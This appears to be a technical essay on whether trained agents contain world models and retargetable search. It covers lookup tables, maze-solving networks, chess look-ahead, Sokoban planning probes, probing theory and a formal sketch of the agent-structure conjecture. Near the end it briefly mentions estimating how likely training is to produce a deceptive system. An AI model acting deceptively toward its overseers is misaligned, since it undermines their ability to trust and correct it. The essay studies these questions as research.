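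Anyone can retarget the table by entering another goal. The table must also store the number of the goal cell while it runs, and overwriting that number sends it by the shortest route to another cell. Someone can also retarget it through its parameters, by copying the 100 entries for one goal over the 100 entries for another. The part that specifies the goal can be identified exactly, and the table is competent at every goal, but it never works out a route.

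A breadth-first search, like the mapping program's, does the same job by computation. It works outwards from the goal, numbering each cell by its distance from it, and then steps from the current cell to a neighbour with a lower number. The code is about a dozen lines, perhaps 3,000 bits, and another 180 bits record which neighbouring cells have a wall between them. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the table needs 100 million entries, or 200 million bits, while the search program with its map needs about 23,000 bits.

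So the objection is weaker for large domains, where a table would be too long to be plausible. It is weaker still if the maze can change. The small grid has $2^{180}$ possible arrangements of walls, about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$, and a table would need 10,000 entries for each arrangement. But then the table's length rules it out, and retargeting helps only by increasing the number of cases the system has to cover.

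### Making the test stricter

The test could also use goals that never came up in training. If the maker of the table left out ten of the goal cells, the table is missing all 1,000 entries for those goals. The search program handles them like any others, but a simple rule might too. In a grid without walls, "reduce the distance in rows, then in columns" reaches every cell, including new ones, without a table or a search. The new goals therefore have to be ones for which this kind of direct rule fails.

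The requirement can also be too strict. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a commenter considers the chess engine Stockfish, which certainly searches. It relies on specialised heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win, and on a table of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search routine would still run, but the heuristics and the table would be useless, so Stockfish would probably pursue the new goal badly. Failure at a new goal is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't search.

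One could also require that computation grow with the difficulty of the problem. In an open grid, a breadth-first search examines up to 4 cells besides the starting cell for a goal one move away, and up to 60 for a goal five moves away. Using the table takes one lookup in both cases. But many neural networks do the same amount of computation on every input because they have a fixed number of layers. Such a network could do a limited search in parallel and still fail this requirement.

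The strongest additional condition is that the system evaluates future states internally, which nobody can establish from its behavior alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The table fails this condition because it contains no predictions. The condition also links search to world models, since a system can't evaluate a plan without some model of what its actions do.

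An experiment can therefore support the claim that a system represents a plan, that it evaluates alternatives, or that it has a goal that someone can change. One of these claims can be true of a system without the others being true, and the best evidence for each comes from different networks.

### Moving the cheese

The 3.5-million-parameter maze network of Mini and colleagues is the best-known case of researchers moving a network's target by editing its activations. To test what the network's eleven cheese-tracking channels do, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze and replaced the channels' values with values from a run on another. They measured the effect at squares where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Over 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was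 in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also some other information.

They then set values by hand and measured how directly the network went to the corresponding square. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to that square. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every move in a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path only 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

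This shows that the network's target can be partly changed. It doesn't show that the network represents a plan, because the channels encode the cheese's location but not a route to it, and Mini and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares routes.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal or a belief. If the channels are the network's record of where the cheese is, the edit made that record false, and the network pursued the same goal in the wrong place. The mapping program has the same ambiguity. Moving the exit to another square on its map would produce the same route as replacing "the exit" with that square in its goal. The two edits would have different effects only if the program used the exit's position for something else, such as reporting where the exit is. Making the network look for a different kind of object would be a clearer change of goal.

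*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to change a trained agent's goals. The researchers trained a network with about 5 million parameters on Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely next aims from its activations, but probes that saw only the raw observation did equally well. Editing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

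Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained versions of the agent further with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained version.

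The transplanted weights can hold much more information than a goal requires, even though they are a small percentage of the network. Naming one goal out of a hundred takes about 7 bits, whereas 500 weights at 16 bits each hold 8,000 bits. The copies had also practised the new task for 50 million steps, so the transplant may have carried skills along with the goal. The researchers conclude that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range reasoning that someone could redirect to a new target. The weights seemed specific to individual goals the agent had met in training.

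### Look-ahead in chess

The evidence for represented plans is stronger. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses a separate program to search through positions, but they switched that program off, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network's 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

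The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced or deleted small parts of these activations and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct first move.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations, in layer 10, at the square where the third move lands | Average drop of 1.88, as from 50% to 13% | 0.55 for the most sensitive of 61 other squares |
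| Delete one attention link from the third move's square to the first move's | Drop of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller for the other 4,095 links in the same head together |
| Stop attention heads specialised for the third move's piece from reading its square | Drop of at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect for heads specialised in other pieces |
| Predict where the third move lands with a simple probe | 92% correct | 15% for a network with random weights |

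The last row shows that the network represents a later move, and the other rows show that its choice of the first move depends on that representation. So the network has a plan, at least in the sense that a future move it represents influences its present one. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which one might call search. They also chose difficult positions in which look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play.

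Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison between lines of play. He used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. When he disrupted the square of one follow-up, the probability of the other first move often rose, as one would expect if the network scores both lines. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less likely makes others more likely. Two separate assessments would therefore have the same effect as a deliberate comparison. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth, though probes predicted it poorly. He says he can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

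A network can also compute the right plan without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would output at each point. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual, with somewhat smaller effects.

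The solutions were mostly sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with quiet moves. A separate output, the network's estimated chance of winning, was higher after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to counteract a preference for safe play in the late layers, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This is good evidence that something other than the look-ahead determined the final move. The edit changed how the network weighs safety against attack but didn't replace winning with another aim. Anyone who found the plan in the middle layers and concluded that the network would act on it would have been wrong in all 8,648 cases.

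### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can ruin a level with one wrong push, since boxes can't be pulled. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays it on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers didn't give it a model of the game. The agent stores a set of values in memory for each square and updates them three times before every move.

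Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 values for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

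The paths also change in ways that look like search. They grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once, and in some examples the agent first plans a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. These are selected examples, which Bush and colleagues describe as qualitative evidence. They also report that editing the representations let them make the agent carry out plans they had chosen. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra computation before a move, which would be expected if it uses that computation to improve its plans.

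Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly worked out how a network of this type does it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network stores future moves in particular channels, and the weights that connect neighbouring squares encode how each action changes a position. A planned move at one square therefore activates the next square along the path. Obstacles have negative values. When a path runs into one, the same weights carry the negative value back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another path develop.

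This is the clearest evidence of evaluation in any of these networks, because it explains how a bad plan disappears. The weights are also part of a model of the dynamics. The evaluation is limited, since a blocked path is a simple kind of failure, but it isn't a stored answer like those in a lookup table.

The Sokoban agents provide little evidence of a changeable goal. They push boxes to other squares if someone moves the targets on the board, but that is retargeting by input. Steering an agent into a chosen plan changes its route but doesn't show whether anything inside the agent specifies that boxes belong on targets. *Searching for Goals* says that the game makes retargeting infeasible. An agent could plan well even if its only goal were built into how it plans, with no separate specification to replace.

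### Language models

A user can easily retarget a language model through its input by asking for something else. Language models accept a much wider range of goals than the 100-cell table, but the same question arises about what happens inside them.

The rhyme experiment is evidence that the model represented a plan, because the planned word affected the word before it. It is also evidence of a small, changeable goal, because replacing the planned word changed how the line ended, though a rhyme is a goal for only one line. The experiment doesn't show that the model considered several rhymes and rejected some.

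The results are weaker for goals that take many steps. Arghal and colleagues recovered a maze from a language model's activations, which is stronger evidence that the model represents a state than that it represents a plan. Their edits did not reliably change the model's moves, so they did not establish that it has a changeable goal either.

*Searching for Goals* suggests that the difficulty with unfamiliar goals might matter less for agents built on language models. These models learn from so much text that they may already have something specific to almost any goal a person would want to give them. If so, they could be very retargetable in practice without a general search process, making them more like the goal-conditioned table than the mapping program.

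### Many heuristics and no single goal

The opposing view is that trained systems consist largely of context-specific heuristics and no single place in them stores a goal. The maze network fits this view well. No edit worked as well as moving the real cheese, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. Whether the network went to the cheese also depended partly on the straight-line distance to it, even when the number of steps was the same. The late layers of the chess network and the weights of the Craftax agent also fit this view.

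A commenter on Wentworth's proposal gives a general reason to expect this. A system that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, so its success depends mainly on which plans it generates. If training has tuned the generator to one goal, changing the criterion for choosing among the plans achieves little. For example, suppose a program generates ten routes that all lead to the exit. If someone retargets it to the opposite corner, it can at best take the route that passes nearest to that corner.

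Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, a search can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between two cells to help decide where to look first. This heuristic works for all 10,000 combinations of start and goal in the small grid. He also argues that calling the same search on many subproblems is so useful that training should favor a process that accepts arbitrary goals. The commenter found such a design plausible, but still expected trained systems to be closely tuned to their tasks and search to play a minor role.

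Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when each side would be right. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search process that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the situations. The best $x$ maximises

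$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two situations, the best search process contributes one bit and raises the total per situation from 5,000 to 5,000.5 bits, so heuristics provide nearly all of the total. With 1,000 situations, heuristics alone provide 10 bits per situation, while using all of $P$ for search provides 100.

The numbers depend on an invented cost function, and Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy. The model also assumes that situations have nothing in common, although heuristics often carry over between them. But it explains why a network trained on only one kind of maze might gain little from a replaceable goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to favour search and a preference for fast programs to favour heuristics worked out in advance.

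People seem to be a mixture as well. Wentworth argued that they must have a retargetable search process, because an employee can organise an event one week and find housing for thirteen people the next. The commenter doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human by editing the brain, even with full knowledge of how it works. Wentworth thought this was basically possible but would produce someone quite unlike a normal person. He said that most people act from habit most of the time, whereas someone whose search process had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly.

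## Systems on which the criteria disagree

The mapping program meets almost any criterion for containing a world model and a search process. The criteria disagree about systems that share only some of its features. Six of these are useful for comparison:

- The *lookup table* acts perfectly on every history and goal that it lists.
- *Flint's agent* adjusts its plan to fit many sampled models of the world and stores none of them.
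- The *unused map* is the hybrid program that draws a grid but takes every move from the table.
- The *untrained network* has random weights.
- The *wall follower* keeps its left hand on the wall.
- The *bad planner* is the mapping program with a faulty search routine, so it draws accurate maps but often fails to reach the exit.

*Causal abstraction* is a criterion for when a network implements an algorithm. The network qualifies if changes to its internal states have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables, under a fixed translation called an *alignment map*. If any translation is allowed, even an untrained network with random weights can meet this criterion. Such a network usually turns different inputs into different activations, so some translation can recover every variable of the algorithm from the activations. The translation can also pair each setting of the variables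 with activations that produce the right output, provided the network can produce that output.

In the table below, "depends" means that the criterion leaves open a choice that determines the verdict. The question after "depends" states that choice.

| Criterion | Lookup table | Flint's agent | Unused map | Untrained network | Wall follower | Bad planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics is recoverable from behaviour | Depends: do its goals include the bets? | Depends: is it competent at the bets? | Depends: as for the table | No: it fails at nearly every goal | No: it takes no goals | No: its failures hide what it knows |
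| Goals and beliefs are the best description | Yes: "it wants the exit" predicts its moves | Yes: they predict its plan | Yes: it has the table's policy | No: no goal predicts it well | Depends: what is the rival description? | Depends: which planning errors may the observer assume? |
| State is readable from internals and used | No: a probe has to learn each row separately | Depends: must the model be stored? | No: nothing uses the map | No: it is the control that others must beat | No: it keeps no map | Yes: its planner reads the map |
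| Implements "draw a map, then search it" | Depends: how much may the translation compute? | Depends: same choice | Depends: same choice | Depends: yes if there is no limit | No: its state doesn't determine a map | Map yes; search depends on the same choice |
| Good action requires the information in memory | Yes: the row number records the history | Depends: do stored observations count as memory? | Yes: in the row number | No: it doesn't act well | No: it needs only the walls beside it | No: it doesn't act well |
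| Model and search are separate parts | No: it returns moves, not plans | Depends: is scoring a model a query? | No: its map answers no queries | No: it has no such parts | No: it never makes a plan | Model yes; search depends: how good must plans be? |
| Competently pursues a new target after a change | Depends: how new must the target be? | Yes: it can restart with another loss | Depends: as for the table | No: it pursues nothing | No: no part names a destination | No: it seldom arrives |

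The lookup table and the unused map get the same verdict in every row, although only the second draws an accurate map. Only a weaker criterion that required just a readable state would separate them. In the fourth row, allowing an unlimited translation would give every system a "yes" except the wall follower, which has discarded the observations that a map would need.

### The wall follower

In a maze without loops, 100 squares are joined by exactly 99 passages. A program that always follows the wall on its left goes through each passage at most once in each direction, so it finds the exit within 198 moves from any starting square. Judged only on whether it reaches the exit, the wall follower does as well on these mazes as the mapping program.

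Suppose someone opens a passage and leaves a free-standing block of wall with a corridor around it. If the wall-following program starts by following that block, it will circle forever unless the exit is on its path. The mapping program would detect that it had returned to a square on its grid and try something else.

Whether a wall follower has the goal of reaching the exit depends on what an observer compares that description with. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues compares how well the goal and random choice predict the program's moves, and rates the program as somewhat goal-directed. But the rule "keep your left hand on the wall" predicts every move exactly, while the goal description wrongly implies that the program won't re-enter a dead end it has already explored.

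The wall follower's success carries information about its surroundings, because an observer who knows that it always succeeds can infer that its mazes have no loops that trap it. But this information applies to the whole class of mazes, and the observer can't use it to infer where the walls are in any particular maze.

### Behaviour or internals?

The table reaches the exit every time without a map, while the bad planner often gets lost despite having an accurate map. Criteria based on behaviour tend to favour the table, and criteria based on internal states favour the bad planner.

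Richens and colleagues defend the behavioural criterion by comparing their extraction algorithm with probes. A network's activations determine its policy, but the policy doesn't determine the activations, so recovering a model from the policy requires less access to the network than probing does. Their result also depends only on how competent the agent is, whereas a probe may need retraining when the network or its environment changes, and the probe may itself supply part of the model.

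The point about access is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm only works on an agent that accepts thousands of specially designed goals, while a probe also works on a program built for a single exit. The link to competence is a better argument, since anyone can measure how often an agent fails. But a test tied to competence may not detect the bad planner's knowledge, as Richens and colleagues concede.

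Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer criteria based on a system's internals, partly because the disputes in this field are about how systems work. They add that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the tests. A perfect test record doesn't settle that, because nobody observes a system's behavior on every possible input.

For example, suppose an auditor tries 10,000 of the maze program's 1,048,576 complete histories, chosen at random, and finds no errors. She can be 95% confident that the program makes errors on fewer than about 315 of the 1,048,576. This bound is the same for the mapping program and the lookup table. It does not apply to mazes that an opponent has chosen because the program fails on them. To predict what will happen in longer mazes, for which the table has no rows, she has to know which of the two programs she is testing.

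Internals also matter to anyone who wants to change the system. If a world model determines the output, they can edit that world model and predict what the system will do next.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes an argument that connects behavioural and internal criteria. The philosopher John Searle imagined a program that converses perfectly but understands nothing. His critics replied that he was encouraging people to picture something like a giant lookup table, which couldn't fit in the observable universe. They said that to explain how a compact, efficient program could converse so well, one would have to suppose that it represents concepts and can reason. On this argument, behaviour is evidence about a program's internals when the program's size and running time are limited. The paper takes no position on whether the compact program would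 be conscious and the table would not.

Behaviour is the better guide to whether a system has acquired certain information, at least if outsiders can set its goals. But people usually ask whether a system has a world model because they want to know what it will do outside the tested range, and behaviour is a poor guide to that.

### Are intervention tests circular?

The best evidence for internal models comes from editing them. When researchers changed a disc on Othello-GPT's represented board, the network's predictions changed to suit the new board. In a footnote, Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence "risks circular reasoning". Their argument has three steps:

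1. The test requires the agent to adapt its behaviour correctly after an intervention on its world model.
2. This amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions.
3. An agent that performs well under enough interventions must have a causal model, so the test assumes what it is supposed to show.

The third step relies on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). They describe the environment as a network of variables that cause one another. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the variables. A *local intervention* changes one variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the others, such as adding five degrees to a temperature. A *mixture* applies different local interventions with certain probabilities.

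Suppose the agent's expected utility is within $\delta$ of the best possible after every such mixture. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely tuned cases, its policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. For small $\delta$, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, though the model may omit weak causal links. The proof uses an oracle that returns the agent's policy for any mixture. The proof varies the mixture until the best decision changes, then calculates the probabilities from the point where this happens.

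The best reply to the charge of circularity is that experimenters test whether the agent responds consistently instead of assuming it will, and the agent can fail. The unused map fails the test, and so did the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied, whose moves didn't change reliably when the researchers edited its activations. If a positive result implies that the system has a model, the result is good evidence and the reasoning isn't circular.

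The charge would otherwise apply to Richens and colleagues' own theorem, which also assumes that the agent performs well. They defend that assumption by saying that "competence can be measured", but consistency under interventions can be measured too.

The second step is also doubtful, because the two kinds of intervention are different. Richens and Everitt change the environment and ask whether the agent still does well in it. Editing Othello-GPT's activations leaves the game unchanged. If the edit works, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board but may be illegal in the real game, so it does worse at the real game. To apply the theorem, one would have to assume that editing the network's representation of a disc is equivalent to changing the disc itself, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

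The theorem also assumes much more than any such experiment shows. Its premise covers every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, while the Othello researchers changed one disc at a time. The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, so it can apply to predicting legal moves but not to pushing boxes in Sokoban.

The reply therefore answers the charge as Richens and colleagues state it, but not a narrower version. If researchers keep adjusting the translation until the interventions come out as expected, the test can't fail, so passing it shows nothing. This happens with the untrained network and an unrestricted alignment map. In the Othello experiments, the researchers fitted the probe to board positions and then used it to choose the edits, so the edits could still have failed to change the network's moves as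 expected. Researchers who do fit the translation to interventions can get a similar safeguard by restricting the translation and testing it on interventions they didn't use to fit it.

### Where the information is, and who does the work

The dispute about behaviour and internals often merges two questions. One is whether a system's states or choices contain the information that a world model would. The other is whether the system itself has built a model from that information, or whether whoever extracts the information builds the model.

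*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between mutual information and usable information with intercepted coded messages. In the standard theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For a person reading the coded text, they carry almost no usable information. No calculation on the messages can increase their mutual information with the plans, but deciphering them makes that information usable.

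Xu and colleagues make this exact by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ be the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any rule in the family achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $Z$, and let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ be the same without $Z$. The *usable information* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z).$$

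If the family contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

The colour of an Othello disc is a simple example. It is the product $c = mp$, where $m$ encodes whose disc it is and $p$ encodes whose turn it is. If $m$ and $p$ are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, together they carry one bit about the colour, but the usable information for linear readers is zero because a linear reader cannot multiply them. If the network multiplies them and stores the result, the usable information rises to one bit, although the total information about the colour has not changed.

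*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) discusses a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds for a reader who already has something else. If the reader already has the system's input $X$, the quantity is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z).$$

This quantity is always zero for a deterministic network if readers are unlimited, because the activations $Z$ are computed from $X$ and so add no information to it. It can be positive if readers are limited, and it is one bit in the Othello example, with $m$ and $p$ as the input and $c$ as the activation. A positive value means that the system has computed something the reader couldn't have computed alone. This is a graded form of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that a model be learned.

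### The cost of extraction

Counting the bits in the extraction procedure is another way to divide the work. Suppose the maze is a 10 × 10 grid, which has 180 places where a wall could stand between two squares. After the program has made 20 observations, an outsider wants to know whether it has seen a wall at one of those places.

- If the program keeps a grid, the outsider needs to know which memory cell to read. Naming one of 180 cells takes 8 bits.
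- If it keeps only a record of its observations and moves, the outsider has to replay them to work out where each wall was. A routine for that might take a few thousand bits, and it is itself a program for drawing maps.
- If it keeps the row number of a table whose rows are in random order, the outsider needs a list with an answer for every complete history. That takes up to 1,048,576 bits for this one place, and up to about 189 million for all 180.

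All three memories determine the answer, but only the grid has it ready to read.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure such costs for real probes. They imagine that Alice knows the correct label for every word in a text and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the network's activations. She can send him a probe and then correct its mistakes. The total length of the message is

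$$L = L(\text{probe}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{probe, activations}).$$

If the activations have a clear structure, a short probe makes few mistakes, so the message is short. Bob can instead train the probe on the labels he has received so far. The message is then short if a few examples are enough to learn the rule. The two methods gave similar results.

Their example is labelling about 950,000 words as nouns, verbs and so on, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. Sending the labels without any help would take about 5.2 million bits. For comparison, they used a control task with random labels, one for each word in the vocabulary. These are their results for the first method:

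| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the probes differ by less than six percentage points in accuracy, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. The probe can learn both tasks, but it has to contain more of the answer itself when the labels are random.

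The older remedy is *selectivity*, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed as a check on whether a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself rather than the activations. It is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The message lengths show that the layer 0 activations have structure relevant to grammar, but selectivity there is −2.6 points, which wrongly suggests that they have none.

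Selectivity also depends on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on a control task when given activations from a randomly initialised model. The trained network's activations therefore made the random labels easier to learn too, perhaps by making words easier to tell apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but selectivity can't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

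### Limits on the translator

A short procedure can still do a lot of computing, so measuring its length in bits isn't enough. A dozen lines of code, for example, can solve any maze. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* addresses this problem in its reply to the *waterfall argument*, which says that a waterfall can count as playing chess because someone can label its initial states as positions and its final states as moves. The paper argues that anyone who used the waterfall to choose a move would have to translate the position into water and the water back into a move. They would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves to do this, so they wouldn't need the waterfall.

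Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they wanted to define the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently. They planned to count a problem as hardest if every other problem in this group could be translated into it. But if the translation may use any efficient method, it can solve the original problem without using the other one, so every problem qualifies. They therefore limited the translation to a weaker kind of computation, such as one with very little memory.

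For the maze, this means that the translator must be too weak to find a route if we claim that the network searches, and too weak to draw a map if we claim that the network has one. The untrained network then fails, because its translator would have to do the mapping and the searching.

By this standard, the extraction algorithm of Richens and colleagues contributes little. In Nayebi's version for agents that choose at random, the outsider records how likely the agent is to bet on "more than $k$ successes" for each $k$ from 0 to $n$, adds up these probabilities, subtracts a half and divides by $n$. Most of the effort goes into asking the questions, whose number grows as $n|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. So the outsider isn't supplying the model. But if the agent is a lookup table, it isn't working anything out either, because its maker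 did that in advance.

The table and the bad planner also differ in how much work it takes to extract a map from them. The planner's map is easy to read, while drawing a map from the table's row number takes at least as much work as drawing one from the observations. But the unused map is also easy to read, even though the system never reads it, so this criterion has to be combined with an intervention that tests whether the system uses the map.

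The measure also depends on the range of questions. For a single known maze, the extraction procedure that takes the least computation ignores the system and prints the map. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* makes a similar point with a number. People can see at once that 432,150 isn't prime because it ends in 0, though they find it hard to decide whether an arbitrary large number is prime. An outsider who measures how much computation extraction takes has to specify which mazes the procedure must handle, just as someone who measures competence has to specify the goals.

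Finally, researchers have to choose a reader. Linear probes are convenient, but the later layers of a network aren't limited to linear rules. If those layers can multiply $m$ by $p$, then a network that never stores a disc's colour can still use it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the structure in data relative to an observer with a given amount of computing power. For a claim about what a system contains, the most relevant observer is probably the rest of the system. The family $\mathcal{V}$ should then include the functions that the later layers can compute, but researchers often don't know what those are.

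## Why there is no accepted formal statement

A formal statement of the agent-structure conjecture would have to define what counts as a world model and a search process, and specify which systems and environments it covers. Alex Altair made the fullest attempt in 2024. His sketch shows which definitions are missing, but it doesn't include a statement that could be true or false.

### Altair's sketch

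Altair describes two machines that take turns. The environment has a state $s$, and the policy has a memory $m$. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the environment then changes to the state

$$s' = \Phi_{\text{env}}\big(s,\ \text{act}(\Phi_\pi(m, \text{obs}(s)))\big).$$

Here obs produces the observation, $\Phi_\pi$ updates the memory, act reads an action from the new memory, and $\Phi_{\text{env}}$ changes the environment. Altair calls the second machine a policy, but because it includes a memory and an update rule, it is really an implementation. The rest of the sketch uses these symbols:

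- $ENV$ is the class of environments that a policy might face.
- $POL$ is the class of policies, which should include lookup tables, ideal agents and less tidy systems such as neural networks.
- $\text{perf}(\pi,t)$ is a number for how well policy $\pi$ has done by time $t$ across all of $ENV$.
- $\delta$ is the shortfall from ideal performance that the theorem allows.
- $n$ is the greatest description length it allows.
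- $\text{struct}(\pi)$ is the policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 (perhaps for a lookup table) to 1 (for an ideal agent).

Let $POL(t,\delta,n)$ be the policies of length at most $n$ that are within $\delta$ of ideal performance at time $t$. Altair hopes for a theorem that every policy in this set satisfies

$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t,\delta,n).$$

Anyone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it must have. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, the network would score at least 0.8. The bound is trivially true if $\varepsilon$ is always 1, so Altair wants $\varepsilon$ to approach zero as the policies run for longer and the allowed shortfall gets smaller. (He writes the limit with $\delta$ going to infinity, apparently a slip left over from a version that used performance itself.)

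In the maze example, the 20-step table takes about 4.2 million bits. If $n$ is 5 million, that table can be in the set at $t = 20$, but a 21-step table would need 8.4 million bits, which is over the limit. The limit $n$ also can't be too low, because an ideal agent has to fit within it.

Altair says this is still not a conjecture, because he has given most of the objects only type signatures, which specify what goes into a function and what comes out. For example, struct takes a policy and returns a number between 0 and 1, but nothing determines which number. Performance is almost as loosely defined. Altair suggests expected utility, averaged over environments, but suspects that just a ranking of the environment's states might be enough.

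Even with these gaps, the limit looks too strong if structure is defined strictly. Suppose an ideal agent takes 10,000 bits, and someone scrambles its code into a 10,020-bit program that behaves identically but has no separate parts. If $n$ is at least 10,020, this program stays in the set however long it runs and however small $\delta$ is. So $\varepsilon$ can't approach zero unless the scrambled program scores 1.

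Kwa avoids this problem by claiming only that a capable system "very likely" has the structure, but a formal version of that claim needs a probability distribution over policies. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, the scrambled program is about a million times less probable than the ideal agent. But there are also about a million times as many bit strings of the longer length, so the conclusion depends on how many of them are working programs without agent structure. Altair hopes a theorem would replace the informal counting arguments people use to estimate how likely training is to produce a deceptive system.

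### What a measure of structure has to do

A measure of structure must depend on the implementation, or the mapping program and the lookup table would get the same score. But renaming a program's variables or reordering the neurons in a layer shouldn't change the score. The difficulty is specifying which changes to an implementation should affect the score.

Suppose a programmer replaces the mapping program's search for one history with the stored answer, as programmers often do to save time. After 2,097,150 such replacements, the program is the lookup table. If none of them changes the score, the table scores 1. If the table scores 0, each replacement must lower the score by about one two-millionth on average, so storing an answer can't always leave the score unchanged. A length limit would stop the process partway, but someone would still have to decide what score a program gets when a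 quarter of its answers come from a table.

The measure also needs a permitted class of translations from a system's internal states to the variables of a model or a search. If every translation is allowed, even a network with random weights can qualify. Nayebi proves that if two agents' failure rates approach zero on the same tasks, and neither stores more than those tasks require, their memories differ only by an *invertible recoding*, which pairs each memory state of one agent with exactly one of the other's. Invertible recodings are therefore one candidate for the permitted class, but that class is too broad. When the maze program's sensor makes no mistakes, a complete record of its observations and the table's row number correspond one to one, so a measure that allowed all invertible recodings couldn't distinguish them.

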